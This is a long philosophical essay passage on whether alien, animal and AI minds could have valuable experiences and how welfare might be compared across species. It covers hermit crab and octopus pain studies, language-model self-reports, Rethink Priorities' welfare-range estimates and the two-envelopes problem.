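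The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has seen concerns what happens when a powerful mind pushes a standard to extremes. Sweetness was a fairly good sign of nourishment among the foods our ancestors could find, but there is no reason to expect the sweetest of all possible substances to be nourishing. Similarly, an AI's goals might agree fairly well with ours in ordinary circumstances, but the agreement may break down when the AI searches every possible arrangement of matter for the one that best meets its goals. We should then expect the arrangement it chooses to be about as good, by our standards, as one picked at random, and a random arrangement is worth almost nothing.

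Carlsmith says this argument isn't airtight, because someone would have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. For sweetness and nourishment, the explanation is that a substance can be sweet without feeding anyone. If an AI aimed at happiness but had a slightly odd idea of which kind is best, it might fill the universe with a slightly odd kind of happiness, which is very different from filling it with paperclips.

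The argument also applies to people. Two utilitarians may agree about almost every everyday decision, but if one wants as much bliss as possible and the other wants only to prevent suffering, the first would fill the universe with pleasure and the second would be content to leave it empty. Two people who both want bliss might still differ slightly about the perfect pleasure, and each might regard the other's ideal universe as a waste. Taken far enough, this reasoning would lead me to trust only myself with the future, and to stop trusting myself once a book or a love affair had changed my values a little.

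Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would produce a future far better than paperclips. But avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting part of the argument or adding a premise, such as that most humans would agree after enough reflection. He considers this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Humans also differ from one another in their values, which is a problem for anyone who uses the fragility argument to show that only minds with human values could make a good future. If small differences in values are ruinous, most humans can't be trusted with the future either. If they aren't ruinous, some minds that differ from us might make a good future, and we would need to look at what each of them cares about.

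We may also fail to recognise a good future when we see one. The essay *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* imagines showing us videos of two distant worlds, one where alien AIs have replaced us and one where humanity has spent a million years growing into "galaxy-beings". Both videos would look like nonsense to us. The author thinks that a video is poor evidence and that, to judge such a world fairly, we might have to study its inhabitants' decisions in the order they made them and become clever enough to follow their reasons.

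The author still expects the human world to be much better, because our own developing standards would have guided it. Some projects we care about now, such as understanding things and forming families and friendships, could continue in it. Yet the author thinks a world filled with happy humans of the present kind would be much worse than one with a wild variety of descendants, which is the opposite of what the similarity view implies.

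The author also concedes that if we spent a million years reflecting by ourselves, we would probably find the galaxy-beings' world rather empty compared with what it could have been. We would probably also find other outcomes of our own reflection silly if we could see them. But if even worlds that grew out of our own values would seem silly to us, then finding an alien world silly is weak evidence that it is worthless.

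### Could other goods replace humour and love?

Yudkowsky explored this question in *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a novella written to illustrate some points about metaethics. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters consider it a moral duty to eat most of their children, who are conscious and die in agony. The Superhappies have rid themselves of pain, communicate by having sex and are distressed by the suffering of others. They are far more powerful than the other two species.

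The Superhappies propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their children only before they became conscious. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies would have extra infants and eat most of them just before they became conscious. To compensate humans, the Superhappies would learn to make art that humans enjoy and would acquire a sense of humour, though they would still not lie. They would also learn to want more complex pleasures, as long as their total pleasure did not fall significantly.

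The Superhappies offer to take up humour as part of a bargain, and they don't seem to feel that they have been missing anything. It is hard to call their lives without it worthless. An anonymous analysis on the fan site All The Tropes points out that they have friends, create things and make discoveries about the outside world. So they aren't like the mind that only feels as though it has friends, or the mind that makes discoveries without enjoying them. As far as we can tell, they already have most of what Yudkowsky asks for in a good future. If we think their civilisation is very valuable, then a future can be very valuable without humour.

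Humans could find it harder to give up what the Superhappies want to remove. Embarrassment is unpleasant, but many jokes depend on it. The dinner guest with ketchup on his shirt can laugh at himself partly because he is embarrassed. If he had never felt embarrassed, he would just have a shirt to wash. By removing embarrassment, the Superhappies might therefore weaken our sense of humour, even though they acquired one for our sake.

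The same difficulty is more serious for love. Someone who loves a particular person will usually be hurt if that person leaves, and it isn't clear how the Superhappies could remove the hurt without changing the love. In return, they offer humans an experience with no human name that they believe would enhance love on its own terms. If love matters only for how good it feels, this could be more than enough. If it also matters that one person cares about another and wouldn't accept just anyone in her place, a better feeling is no substitute. But this kind of caring doesn't require a human mind, and the Superhappies may already care about their friends in this way.

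The novella has two endings. In the first, humans accept the changes. In the second, which Yudkowsky calls the true ending, the crew prevents the changes by cutting humanity off from the Superhappies. According to All The Tropes, one of the most common reactions among readers was that the first ending was better.

Readers who preferred the second ending needn't think the Superhappies' lives are worth less than ours. A human could dread turning into a Superhappy, as Lila dreaded turning into Mike. This person could refuse the offer because she wants to go on loving her husband as she does now, heartbreak included, and still think the universe is better for having Superhappies in it.

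## How could we tell whether an unfamiliar experience is good or bad?

Readers of *Three Worlds Collide* know that the Superhappies enjoy their lives because Yudkowsky tells them so. We have to infer what real creatures feel from what we can observe, and this gets harder the more they differ from us.

Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, explained why we can't learn much about an unfamiliar experience by imagining it. Most bats find their way by shrieking and listening to the echoes, and they can judge distance, size, shape, movement and texture about as well as we can by looking. If I try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in my mouth and spending the day upside down in an attic, I am imagining what it would be like for me to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Adding to my own experiences or taking parts of them away doesn't help either, because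 I have only human experiences to start from.

Nagel thought that we could form a sketchy idea of a bat's mind from its body and behaviour. We can reasonably believe that bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust, though we don't know exactly how these feel to a bat. This may be enough to tell whether a bat's experience is good or bad, because we can know that a bat's pain is bad for it without knowing what that pain is like. But we might not be able to form even a sketchy idea of a stranger creature's mind. Nagel expected that, if there is conscious life on other planets, we could not describe some of it even with our most general words for experience.

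He also warned against dismissing what we can't imagine. The structure of intelligent Martians' minds might prevent them from understanding human experience. They would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing definite it is like to be human, as we know from being human. A humourless species that took laughter for some kind of fit would be making a similar factual mistake.

### Would it help to try the experience?

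We could avoid the limits of imagination by having the unfamiliar experience ourselves. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, uses the example of becoming a vampire. In Paul (2019), *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Dracula arrives at midnight and demands that you choose whether to become one. Friends who have already become vampires love their new lives, but they say you have to be a vampire to understand why. So you don't know what it would be like or what you would care about afterwards. Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches you something you could learn only by having it and changes your core preferences. Having a child can be transformative. Paul argues that you can't compare beforehand how life would feel with and without such a change, so you can't choose on that basis.

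You can still know something about the experience. People who have never had a kidney stone can tell from other people's groans that it is horrible. Cath also argues in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. For instance, a woman who brought up her younger brothers may have a fair idea of what it is like to be a mother. She would have a much poorer idea of what it is like to be a vampire, and would have to rely on what vampires told her.

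Paul gives two reasons to doubt vampires. They have a reputation for dishonesty, and Dracula's kiss may have twisted their desires. The second reason matters to anyone who dreads such a change, as Lila dreaded turning into Mike. It matters less if we only want to know whether vampires enjoy their lives, because if the kiss makes blood taste wonderful to them, they do enjoy the taste.

John Stuart Mill thought that people who had known two pleasures could tell us which was better. On his test, the better pleasure is the one that all or almost all of these "competent judges" prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If they disagree, we should accept the majority's opinion. Crisp (1997), in a guidebook to Mill's *Utilitarianism*, explains that the judges' preference is only evidence that a pleasure is better, rather than what makes it better, and that the judges could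 be mistaken.

A judge must also have enjoyed both pleasures in the right way. Crisp's example is someone who doesn't understand Hegel but enjoys reading him because it brings back memories of a beautiful lecturer. This person can't tell us much about the pleasures of philosophy. Alan Ryan made the opposite complaint, that a philosopher who is only a half-hearted sensualist can't judge the attractions of debauchery. Crisp replies that many philosophers he knows can fully appreciate physical pleasures.

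The test has a further problem when an experience changes the judge. Mill had to explain why many people who have known intellectual pleasures spend their time on bodily ones. He said the capacity for nobler feelings is a "very tender plant" that dies in many people, so they are no longer competent to judge. Hauskeller (2011), in *No Philosophy for Swine*, objects that this is circular. Mill tells us to find the higher pleasures by asking competent judges, but we can recognise those judges only by their preference for the pleasures he already considers higher.

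There may be no one who can judge between the experiences of different species. Mill was sure that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig, but nobody has been both. Crisp admits this and answers that people eat, drink, sleep, play and have sex, as pigs do, so we have a better idea of a pig's life than a pig has of ours. That is a reasonable answer for pigs, though it probably underrates the pleasure they get from smell. It doesn't help us judge the experiences of an alien whose pleasures have no human counterpart.

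If a surgeon could give a volunteer an alien's brain for a week and then restore her own, the volunteer would judge the alien pleasures that week with alien tastes, and perhaps with no memory of human ones. Afterwards she would have her old tastes back, but her human brain might be unable to remember what the week was like. She could never properly compare the two kinds of pleasure. We would still learn something if the surgeon reported that the volunteer had begged to keep the alien brain, although she might have begged for some reason other than pleasure.

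### What will a crab give up to escape a shock?

Researchers have to infer what animals feel from what they do. A reaction to injury isn't enough evidence, because most animals have nerve cells that detect damage and trigger reflexes, which need not involve any feeling. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews experiments designed to separate reflexes from something more like pain. Experimenters test whether an animal will give up something it badly needs to escape a shock. If its choice depends on the value of what it would lose, it is doing more than reacting automatically.

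Hermit crabs are good subjects because they live in empty snail shells and hardly ever leave one without another to move into. Elwood and Appel gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, raising the voltage each time. Crabs in a type of shell that the species prefers left at an average of 17.7 volts, while those in a less preferred type left at about 15. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* adds that the crabs first flinched at the same voltage in both types of shell. So the crabs probably flinched by reflex but chose to leave.

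In another experiment, researchers raised the voltage to as much as 25 volts and added smells to the water. When the water smelled of a predator, only 41 per cent of the crabs abandoned their shells, compared with 80 per cent when it smelled of a harmless animal and 95 per cent when it had no added smell. The crabs seem to have weighed the shock against the danger of being eaten. But the crabs that left despite the predator's smell did so at about the same voltage as the others. If they were weighing one danger against the other, we might have expected them to stay until the voltage was higher.

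The shocks also had lasting effects. Some crabs stayed in their shells through a series of weaker shocks. When the researchers then offered them a new shell of the same kind, these crabs approached it sooner than crabs that had received no shocks, inspected it less and were more likely to move in. Similar changes appeared even when the researchers waited 24 hours before offering the new shell, so the shocks did more than trigger a simple reflex.

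Elwood concludes that the results are consistent with pain but don't prove it, which seems right. The experiments are good evidence that crabs have more than reflexes, but pain isn't the only other explanation. An engineer could build a small robot that assigns one number to its shell and another to the shock, remembers both, and leaves the shell when the shock's number is larger. It would behave much as the crabs did, but few people would think it was in pain.

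### Do octopuses seek relief?

Pain can also continue when nothing outside the body is causing it, as with a toothache. An animal in continuing pain should like a place where the pain stopped. Researchers often use this idea to test for pain in rats and mice, and Robyn Crook of San Francisco State University applied it to octopuses in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus* (2021).

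According to Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain*, Crook observed whether each octopus preferred a chamber with striped walls or one with spotted walls, then injected dilute acetic acid into one of its arms and shut it in the preferred chamber. After a single session, these octopuses avoided that chamber. They also groomed the injection site. Crook gave other octopuses the acid and then lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, before shutting them in the chamber they had liked less, and they came to prefer it. Lidocaine had no such effect on octopuses injected with harmless salt water instead of acid, so the drug does not seem to have been enjoyable in itself.

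The most natural explanation is that the acid hurt and the lidocaine brought relief. But *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* cites an objection by Schnell and colleagues that the experiment lacked a group of octopuses that got the acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. Without this group, we can't be sure that the drug produced the preference. Octopuses with sore arms might have come to like the second chamber for another reason, such as not having first been hurt there.

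*The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes the kinds of evidence that researchers would like to combine. The animal's nerves, body and behaviour should all respond to an injury. It should protect itself afterwards, and its motives should change, so that it prefers certain places, takes painkillers or gives something up to avoid the injury. Even all of these findings together would not settle the matter, but each makes it harder to explain the evidence by reflexes alone.

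### Can an animal want what it doesn't enjoy?

Pleasure should be easier to study in the same way, since animals seek out what they like. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put thin electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for a brief pulse of current. Some rats with the electrode in certain places pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, and soon stopped when the researchers switched the current off. In later experiments, rats crossed an electrified floor to reach the lever. Many people concluded that Olds and Milner had found the brain's pleasure centre.

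The neuroscientist Kent Berridge gave reasons to doubt that how hard an animal works for something shows how much pleasure it gets from it. He looked for a separate sign of pleasure in rats' faces. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their lips when they taste sugar, and they gape when they taste something bitter. Human babies and apes make similar faces. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation, in some rats' brains. The rats stopped looking for food and would have starved if nobody had fed them. Yet they licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put sugar on their tongues.

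Wanting can also increase without liking. Electrical stimulation of part of the brain can make a rat eat far more, but when Berridge and Elliot Valenstein watched rats' faces during this stimulation, they found no sign that the food tasted better to them. Berridge concluded that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems. We normally want what we like, but an addict may crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure.

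This weakens any argument that a creature enjoys what it seeks. The forum commenter's rat may have enjoyed the brain stimulation, but its eagerness for more is better evidence that it wanted the stimulation than that it liked it. The same doubt applies to the volunteer who begged to keep her alien brain. If a rat can want something without liking it, wanting and liking could differ even more in a mind with a different history, and a creature could spend its life seeking something it never enjoys.

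### Why the evidence gets weaker with distance

Berridge's evidence depends on likeness to humans. We take a rat's licking as a sign of pleasure because babies make the same face when they taste sugar, and we know from our own experience that sugar tastes nice. An octopus can't make that face. Crook could test for relief because lidocaine numbs human pain and there was good reason to think it would work on an octopus's nerves too. Crayfish and amphipods, which are small relatives of shrimps, hide more in the dark after being given shocks. Elwood reports that drugs for human anxiety reduce this effect, and researchers took this to mean that the shocks had made the animals anxious.

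All these inferences start with people, whose feelings we know about, and extend to animals with some of the same behaviour, chemistry or nerves. Rats share all three with us because we inherited them from common ancestors. Octopuses have been evolving separately from humans for more than 500 million years, so they share less with us. A creature that evolved on another planet might share only some behaviour.

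Critics of the octopus research put a lot of weight on the ways octopuses are unlike humans. *Designing Brains for Pain* points out that octopuses that lose a set of brain lobes called the inferior frontal system can still swim away from something harmful. They can also still learn from shocks paired with things they see, because this learning uses different lobes. If pain caused all these reactions, several separate parts of the octopus's brain would have to produce it independently, which the article considers unlikely given how these parts are wired. Someone who thinks octopuses feel pain can reply that pain need not cause every reaction. For example, the escape could be a reflex, and pain could occur only when the animal learns. But they would then have to say where in the brain this pain arises, which nobody knows.

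The likeness that matters may be more abstract than having the same brain parts. Birds lack the layered cortex of mammals, but *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes studies of pigeons and barn owls that found repeated, column-like circuits and richly connected hubs similar to those in mammals. The article suggests looking for connections between what an animal senses, how it values things, what it remembers and what it does. This would let us count evidence from brains that look nothing like ours. We would still be relying on the human case, though, because our main reason for thinking these connections matter is what happens in us when we feel something.

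Weak evidence for a feeling does not mean that the feeling is weak. Thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that a shocked crab is in pain is very different from thinking that its pain is 30 per cent as bad as ours, because if the crab is in pain, it may be in agony.

We can also miss suffering when there is no behaviour to observe. Patients given a muscle-paralysing drug sometimes wake up during surgery and feel the knife, but can't move or cry out. We know this only because some of them remember it and describe it afterwards. An alien in the same position could suffer just as much without our noticing.

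### Can we ask a machine how it feels?

Unlike crabs, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can describe feelings in words. But they learned to do this from human writing, which is full of people describing toothache, boredom and joy. Their descriptions are therefore weaker evidence of feeling than they would be if the models had felt things first and then looked for the words. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem. A system that has learned from such writing can reproduce the signs we use to detect feelings in animals, whether or not it has any feelings. Similarly, a perfect exam score doesn't show that a student understands the subject if he saw the answers beforehand.

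Language models learn their behaviour from text that includes millions of people's accounts of what they felt, so a model can claim feelings it doesn't have without intending to fool anyone. This doesn't show that language models feel nothing, because a model with feelings would have been trained on the same text. Companies also train their models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's denial that it has feelings is no more reliable than its claim to have them. Nagel noted in 1974, before such models existed, that a robot could behave like a person and experience nothing.

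The gaming problem affects tests of behaviour too. In *Can LLMs Make Trade-offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?*, Geoff Keeling and colleagues (2024) gave several language models a test similar to the one with hermit crabs. The models played a game for points and were told that the highest-scoring choice would also cause them pain of a stated intensity. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took the points when the stated pain was mild and gave them up when it was severe. But the models only read about pain, whereas the crabs received real shocks. A model could have learned from human writing that people give up rewards to avoid severe pain, and it could use this knowledge without feeling anything.

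Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a way around part of the problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity inside a model that goes with a concept, such as writing in capital letters. Then, in an unrelated conversation, he added this pattern to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The model couldn't answer correctly by imitating human writing, because nothing in the conversation mentioned the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey added the pattern at the most effective strength and location.

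What a model says about its internal states sometimes depends on those states, though even under the best conditions the model usually missed them. This dependence doesn't show that the model feels anything, since a car's fuel gauge also depends on what is in the tank. The concepts in this experiment were mostly things like capital letters, which are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. To test reports of pleasure in the same way, a researcher would have to know which pattern inside the model is pleasure. The pattern that goes with the word "pleasure" may only help the model talk about pleasure, and we have no independent way to tell whether it does more than that.

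### Existence, valence and intensity

Whether a creature feels anything is a separate question from whether the feeling is good or bad, and one can be easier to answer than the other. If shocked hermit crabs feel anything, it is very probably unpleasant, since they give up good shells to escape the shocks. The main doubt is whether they feel anything. Hardly anyone doubts that a bat has experiences when it uses its sonar, but we have no idea whether an echo from a wall feels pleasant, unpleasant or neither. Language models are harder to assess than either animal, because we don't know whether they feel anything and aren't sure which of their actions would count as trying to get away from something.

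Even when we are fairly sure that an experience exists and is bad, we may know very little about how bad it is. We can learn how strongly an animal wants one thing compared with another by measuring what it will endure for each. The crabs put up with higher voltages to keep a better shell, so they must have wanted it more than a worse one. But they would have left at the same voltages whether the shock and the loss of the shell both felt terrible or were both only slightly unpleasant, so Elwood's measurements can't show how bad either was. To find out whether a crab's shock is worse than a person's toothache, we would need some way to compare the strength of the crab's feelings with ours.

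## How can experiences in different kinds of mind be put on one scale?

We can know that an electric shock hurts a crab and that a toothache hurts a person without knowing which pain is worse. That depends on each pain's intensity, which is how strong it is at a given moment, and on its duration. To say that one pain is twice as bad as another, we also need a scale with a true zero, where an experience is neither good nor bad. Browning (2022) argues in *The Measurability of subjective animal welfare* that we have good enough reason to measure animals' feelings on such a scale.

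Beings may differ in their welfare range, which is the distance between the best and the worst that a being can feel at a given time. If a person's feelings run from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5, the chicken's welfare range is a tenth of the person's. A chicken at its worst, −5, would then suffer less than a person at −10.

### Two otters and some crayfish

We can't infer the intensity of an experience directly from behaviour. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, explains why with the example of two otters she used to work with, Paddy and Sneezy. If we gave them both yabbies, a kind of Australian crayfish, and combined their calls and changes in heart rate into one score, Paddy might score 200 and Sneezy 100. Paddy may enjoy the yabbies twice as much, or Sneezy may enjoy them just as much but be less excitable. The score depends on both how much an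 otter feels and how much it shows, and we can't separate the two from the score alone.

We can compare the otters' feelings only by assuming that the otters are alike in some way. Across many situations, Paddy's scores run from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. If they can feel equally strongly, then 350 from Paddy represents the same delight as 180 from Sneezy. Each otter's score for eating the yabbies is a little over halfway up its own range, so they enjoy the meal equally. If we assume instead that equal scores represent equal feelings, Paddy enjoys the meal twice as much, and her best moments are better than any of his.

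Similar brains, a shared evolutionary history, and agreement between independent signs of feeling can each support either assumption. If Paddy scores higher on all of those signs, she probably feels more.

Such evidence is much harder to find across species. Browning imagines a zoo manager who can afford either a heated rock for one lion or new logs for ten lungfish. The two species have few signs of feeling in common, and even a shared sign can mean different things in different species. Mice urinate in a new place to mark it with their scent, while rats do so out of fear. Prey animals often keep quiet when they are in pain, because a cry might attract a predator. The manager could decide that a lungfish's best possible life matters as much as a lion's, even if the lion feels everything three times as intensely. That would let her choose, but she still wouldn't know which animals would gain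 more.

### Does pain count for more when time seems slow?

Even duration is hard to compare, because an experience can feel longer or shorter than it is by the clock. People in car accidents sometimes feel that everything is happening in slow motion, and some animals may feel like this all the time. Rethink Priorities' *Research summary* suggests that a zebra finch might, while to a leatherback turtle the world might seem to run at four times the speed. If felt duration is what matters, a minute of equally intense pain is worse for the finch than for the turtle.

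One source of evidence is the speed at which a flickering light starts to look steady. As *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* explains, some birds and insects can see flicker that we can't. This may mean that time passes more slowly for them, or only that they have faster eyes.

Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, agrees that felt duration seems to be the right measure, since we naturally judge how well a life goes from the point of view of whoever lives it. But he argues that no existing account of felt duration makes this plausible. On one account, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an animal for which time passes slowly has more frames per second. If each frame contains a short burst of pain followed by a gap, more frames mean more pain. But the pain is worse because it fills more of each minute of clock time,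 not because the minute feels longer.

### Estimating the welfare ranges of farmed animals

The most detailed attempt to compare species is Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which ran from 2021 to 2022 and covered eleven farmed species. The project assumed that hedonism is true and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them. It then tried to estimate each species' welfare range as a fraction of the human one.

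Since nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's feelings directly, the researchers started from what pleasure and pain might be for. These feelings may signal how good or bad something is, let an animal compare its options, or help it learn. The researchers listed about a hundred traits, called proxies, that might go with stronger or richer feelings if one of these ideas is right. Two examples are parental care and reversal learning, which is when an animal stops doing something that no longer brings a reward and switches to something else. They searched the scientific literature for which species have which traits. When they found no evidence either way, they counted that against the animal.

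The researchers then built several models to turn the traits into numbers. They dropped four, including one because critics could say it was biased in favour of animals and another because too much of the data was missing. They ran the remaining models many times with different guesses about the uncertain inputs and pooled the results to get a spread of values for each species. Finally, they made a partial adjustment for flicker speed and another for the chance that the species feels nothing.

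The table gives some of the results, with the human welfare range set at 1.

| Species | Median | Interval (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
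| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The intervals are very wide, and the top of the chicken's is more than four hundred times the bottom. A low figure may reflect doubt about whether an animal feels anything, as well as doubt about how strongly it feels. Assuming that the animals do feel and that hedonism is true, Rethink Priorities is 65 per cent confident that the welfare range of each of the farmed vertebrates is within a factor of ten of that of humans.

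The chicken's median of about a third compares how strongly a chicken and a person can feel at one time. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person, because people live much longer. An animal with half our welfare range that lives ten years has a sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a person who lives eighty.

The estimates are more useful for comparing improvements. Suppose the chicken whose feelings run from −5 to 5 would spend a year at −2.5 in a battery cage, or at −1.25 in a cage-free barn. The barn improves its year by 1.25. If a year of ordinary healthy human life is worth 50, moving forty such hens to the barn for a year does as much good as giving one person an extra healthy year. These numbers are made up, but anyone can replace them with better ones.

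### Are these the right things to measure?

The choice of proxies is the project's weakest point, because we can't check the results against anything. The models record only whether a species has a trait, so a hen and a human both count as caring for their young. Bees score higher than salmon, which Rethink Priorities itself finds implausible. It kept the result because it couldn't find a correction that wasn't arbitrary.

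Browning points out that using such proxies means assuming they correlate with strength of feeling in the same way in every species. The conclusion that Paddy enjoyed her yabbies twice as much relied on the same assumption, but here it is applied to animals that are far less alike. It also isn't obvious that clever animals feel more intensely. Being able to do algebra doesn't make a migraine worse, and a creature that can't work out why it should avoid fire might even need a stronger pain to keep it away. Rethink Priorities replies that some theory of valence or some form of hedonism supports each proxy, and calls its figures placeholders until research improves.

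People who reject hedonism will object that a human life contains goods such as knowledge, which a chicken can't have. Rethink Priorities thinks rejecting hedonism might cut its estimates for animals by about two-thirds but not much more, because pleasure and pain matter a great deal on most theories of welfare. A two-thirds cut would lower its median estimate for chickens to about 0.11.

Hedonism also makes some human abilities count for less than we might expect. Rethink Priorities suggests that people have a much greater variety of feelings than other animals do, but perhaps not much stronger ones, and variety probably doesn't matter to a hedonist. For example, a species that acquired a sense of humour would have a new pleasure, but its welfare range would widen only if the best joke felt better than anything it had enjoyed before.

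Some people would prefer to count neurons. Humans have about 86 billion, far more than a chicken. Brian Tomasik's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* gives arguments on both sides. Bigger brains do more of whatever processing matters, but an animal acts as a single individual however many neurons contribute. We would also need to know which neurons matter, because by one estimate an elephant has 257 billion, three times as many as a person, but 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that much of the human cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people are no less aware than anybody else.

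### The two-envelopes problem

People who agree on how likely each welfare range is could still disagree about what to do. Suppose a chicken's experience is equally likely to matter 1% as much as a similar human experience or just as much, and that we can spare either one person or ten chickens the same kind of injury.

In human units, a chicken counts for either 0.01 or 1, which averages 0.505. Ten chickens then count for 5.05 and the person counts for 1, so we should help the chickens. If we make the chicken the unit instead, the person counts for either 100 or 1, which averages 50.5. Ten chickens count for only 10, so we should help the person. Changing the unit has reduced a chicken's value to about 0.02 of a person, roughly a twenty-fifth of what it was, though we have learned nothing new about chickens.

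Suppose chickens might matter as much as people, or only a hundredth as much. If we measure value in human units, the first possibility dominates the average because a chicken then counts for 1 rather than 0.01. If we measure it in chicken units, the second dominates because a person then counts for 100 rather than 1, so the choice of unit changes which possibility seems to have more at stake.

The name comes from a puzzle about money. You hold one of two envelopes and know that one contains twice as much as the other. If yours contains X, the other is equally likely to contain 2X or half of X, so it seems to be worth 1.25X on average and you should swap. But you could make the same argument if you held the other envelope. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, swapping either gains or loses you $10, because X is $10 when you gain and $20 when you lose. The mistake is using X as a unit when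 its value depends on which possibility is true.

So we need to know whether the human unit or the chicken unit stays the same. Derek Shiller argues in *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* that the human unit does. You know how bad a pricked finger feels, and no discovery about chickens or neurons will make it hurt more or less. If scientists found that chickens feel pain as strongly as we do, we would conclude that chickens suffer more than we had thought, not that we suffer less. On this view, 0.505 is the right average.

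Michael St. Jules defends a similar position in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*. He quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who sprained an ankle playing football, noticed nothing for five seconds, then felt a rush of pain and hoped that nothing like it happens to fish. We start with our own pain and ask how much of it there is in other minds. St. Jules also points out that chickens might feel nothing, and any chance of this makes a person's average worth in chicken units infinite or undefined, so the calculation is useless.

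Tomasik accepts this kind of solution only when we are uncertain about facts. Suppose we cared only about how fast certain neurons fire, and had measured this in people but not in elephants. We could then average over the possible results for elephants. But if we are unsure whether a bigger brain matters more in itself, even when the feelings are equally strong, we are uncertain between moral theories, and each theory's numbers have meaning only within that theory. Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by a thousand would change none of its recommendations, but it would make that theory dominate the average.

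Shiller replies that the Moral Weight Project mostly avoids this difficulty, because it assumes a single moral theory and asks only how strongly animals feel. That seems right if there is a fact about how strongly a chicken feels. If there isn't, we are just deciding how to classify the chicken's states, and Tomasik's objection applies again. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* suggests a further reason for doubt: many people don't think the value of a human life stays the same under every moral theory they take seriously, so even the human unit isn't fixed for them.

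### Would an alien use a different ruler?

A commenter on Shiller's essay objected with a thought experiment. You and a friend meet an alien and its friend in space, and an accident sends the two friends drifting in different directions. You can save only one, and your friend is slightly closer. Suppose that moral worth is proportional to the number of neurons. You think there is a 50 per cent chance that the aliens have as many as we do, a 25 per cent chance that they have a tenth as many and a 25 per cent chance that they have ten times as many. On average, an alien is worth 3.025 humans, so you should save the alien's friend. Meanwhile, the alien reasons in the same way about us and wants to save your friend. The commenter thinks this is absurd, because the two of you are in the same position and should both save whoever is closer.

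Shiller answered that you and an alien are not in quite the same position, since each of you knows your own experience from the inside and not the other's. But this knowledge should also affect how likely you think it is that the alien's feelings are stronger or weaker than yours. A man who is six feet tall shouldn't think a stranger is as likely to be twelve feet tall as three, because he knows roughly how tall people are. Likewise, if human feelings are very strong compared with what minds in general can feel, we should expect an alien's to be weaker than ours, though we don't know how strong feelings are in minds in general. Another critic said he had never seen anyone try to estimate how strong they would have expected experience to be before having any, and doubted that the exercise made sense.

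Fixing the human unit removes the contradiction, but the accuracy of the answer still depends on the probabilities we start with. The figure of 0.505 is right only if 0.01 and 1 are still equally likely after we account for how strong our own feelings are.

Measuring everything in human units doesn't bring back the similarity view, because a unit can come from us without favouring us. The foot was originally about the length of a human foot, but a tree isn't taller for being shaped like a foot. In our example, the human unit even favours the chicken. An experience can also score above 1 on the human scale, as the upper estimates for pigs, shrimp and octopuses do, whereas the similarity view implies that no experience could be worth more than a human one, because nothing is more like human experience than human experience itself.

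Likeness can still affect how we measure experiences. A mind that felt a great deal but had none of the traits on the list would get a low score, and Shiller warns against simply extending the project's method to minds that aren't biological. The scale may also be hard to apply to some human goods, because the two-envelopes problem can arise within one person's life. St. Jules says that we may not know whether one of a person's pains matters half as much or twice as much as one of their frustrated wishes.

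### Minds that could feel far more than we do

The scale has no obvious upper end. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being. They are thinking of digital minds, which would run on computers, and assume some of these could be conscious. Robert Nozick described a similar creature in 1974, the "utility monster", which gains so much from whatever others give up that utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it.

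Shulman and Bostrom note that computer hardware can work much faster than neurons, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. This would multiply its welfare only if welfare depends on felt duration rather than calendar time, a view Mogensen doubts.

A mind's feelings could also be stronger than ours. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal or mating adds nearly as many, so natural selection would have favored intense pain more than intense pleasure. An engineer would not have to copy this pattern and could design a mind whose pleasures are at least as strong as our worst pains.

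If desire theories are right, a super-beneficiary could be easier to create. A mind that wanted only that there be at least fourteen stars would have everything it wanted. Some desire theorists would say this desire is too silly to count, but a designer could instead give the mind easily satisfied desires for love and knowledge.

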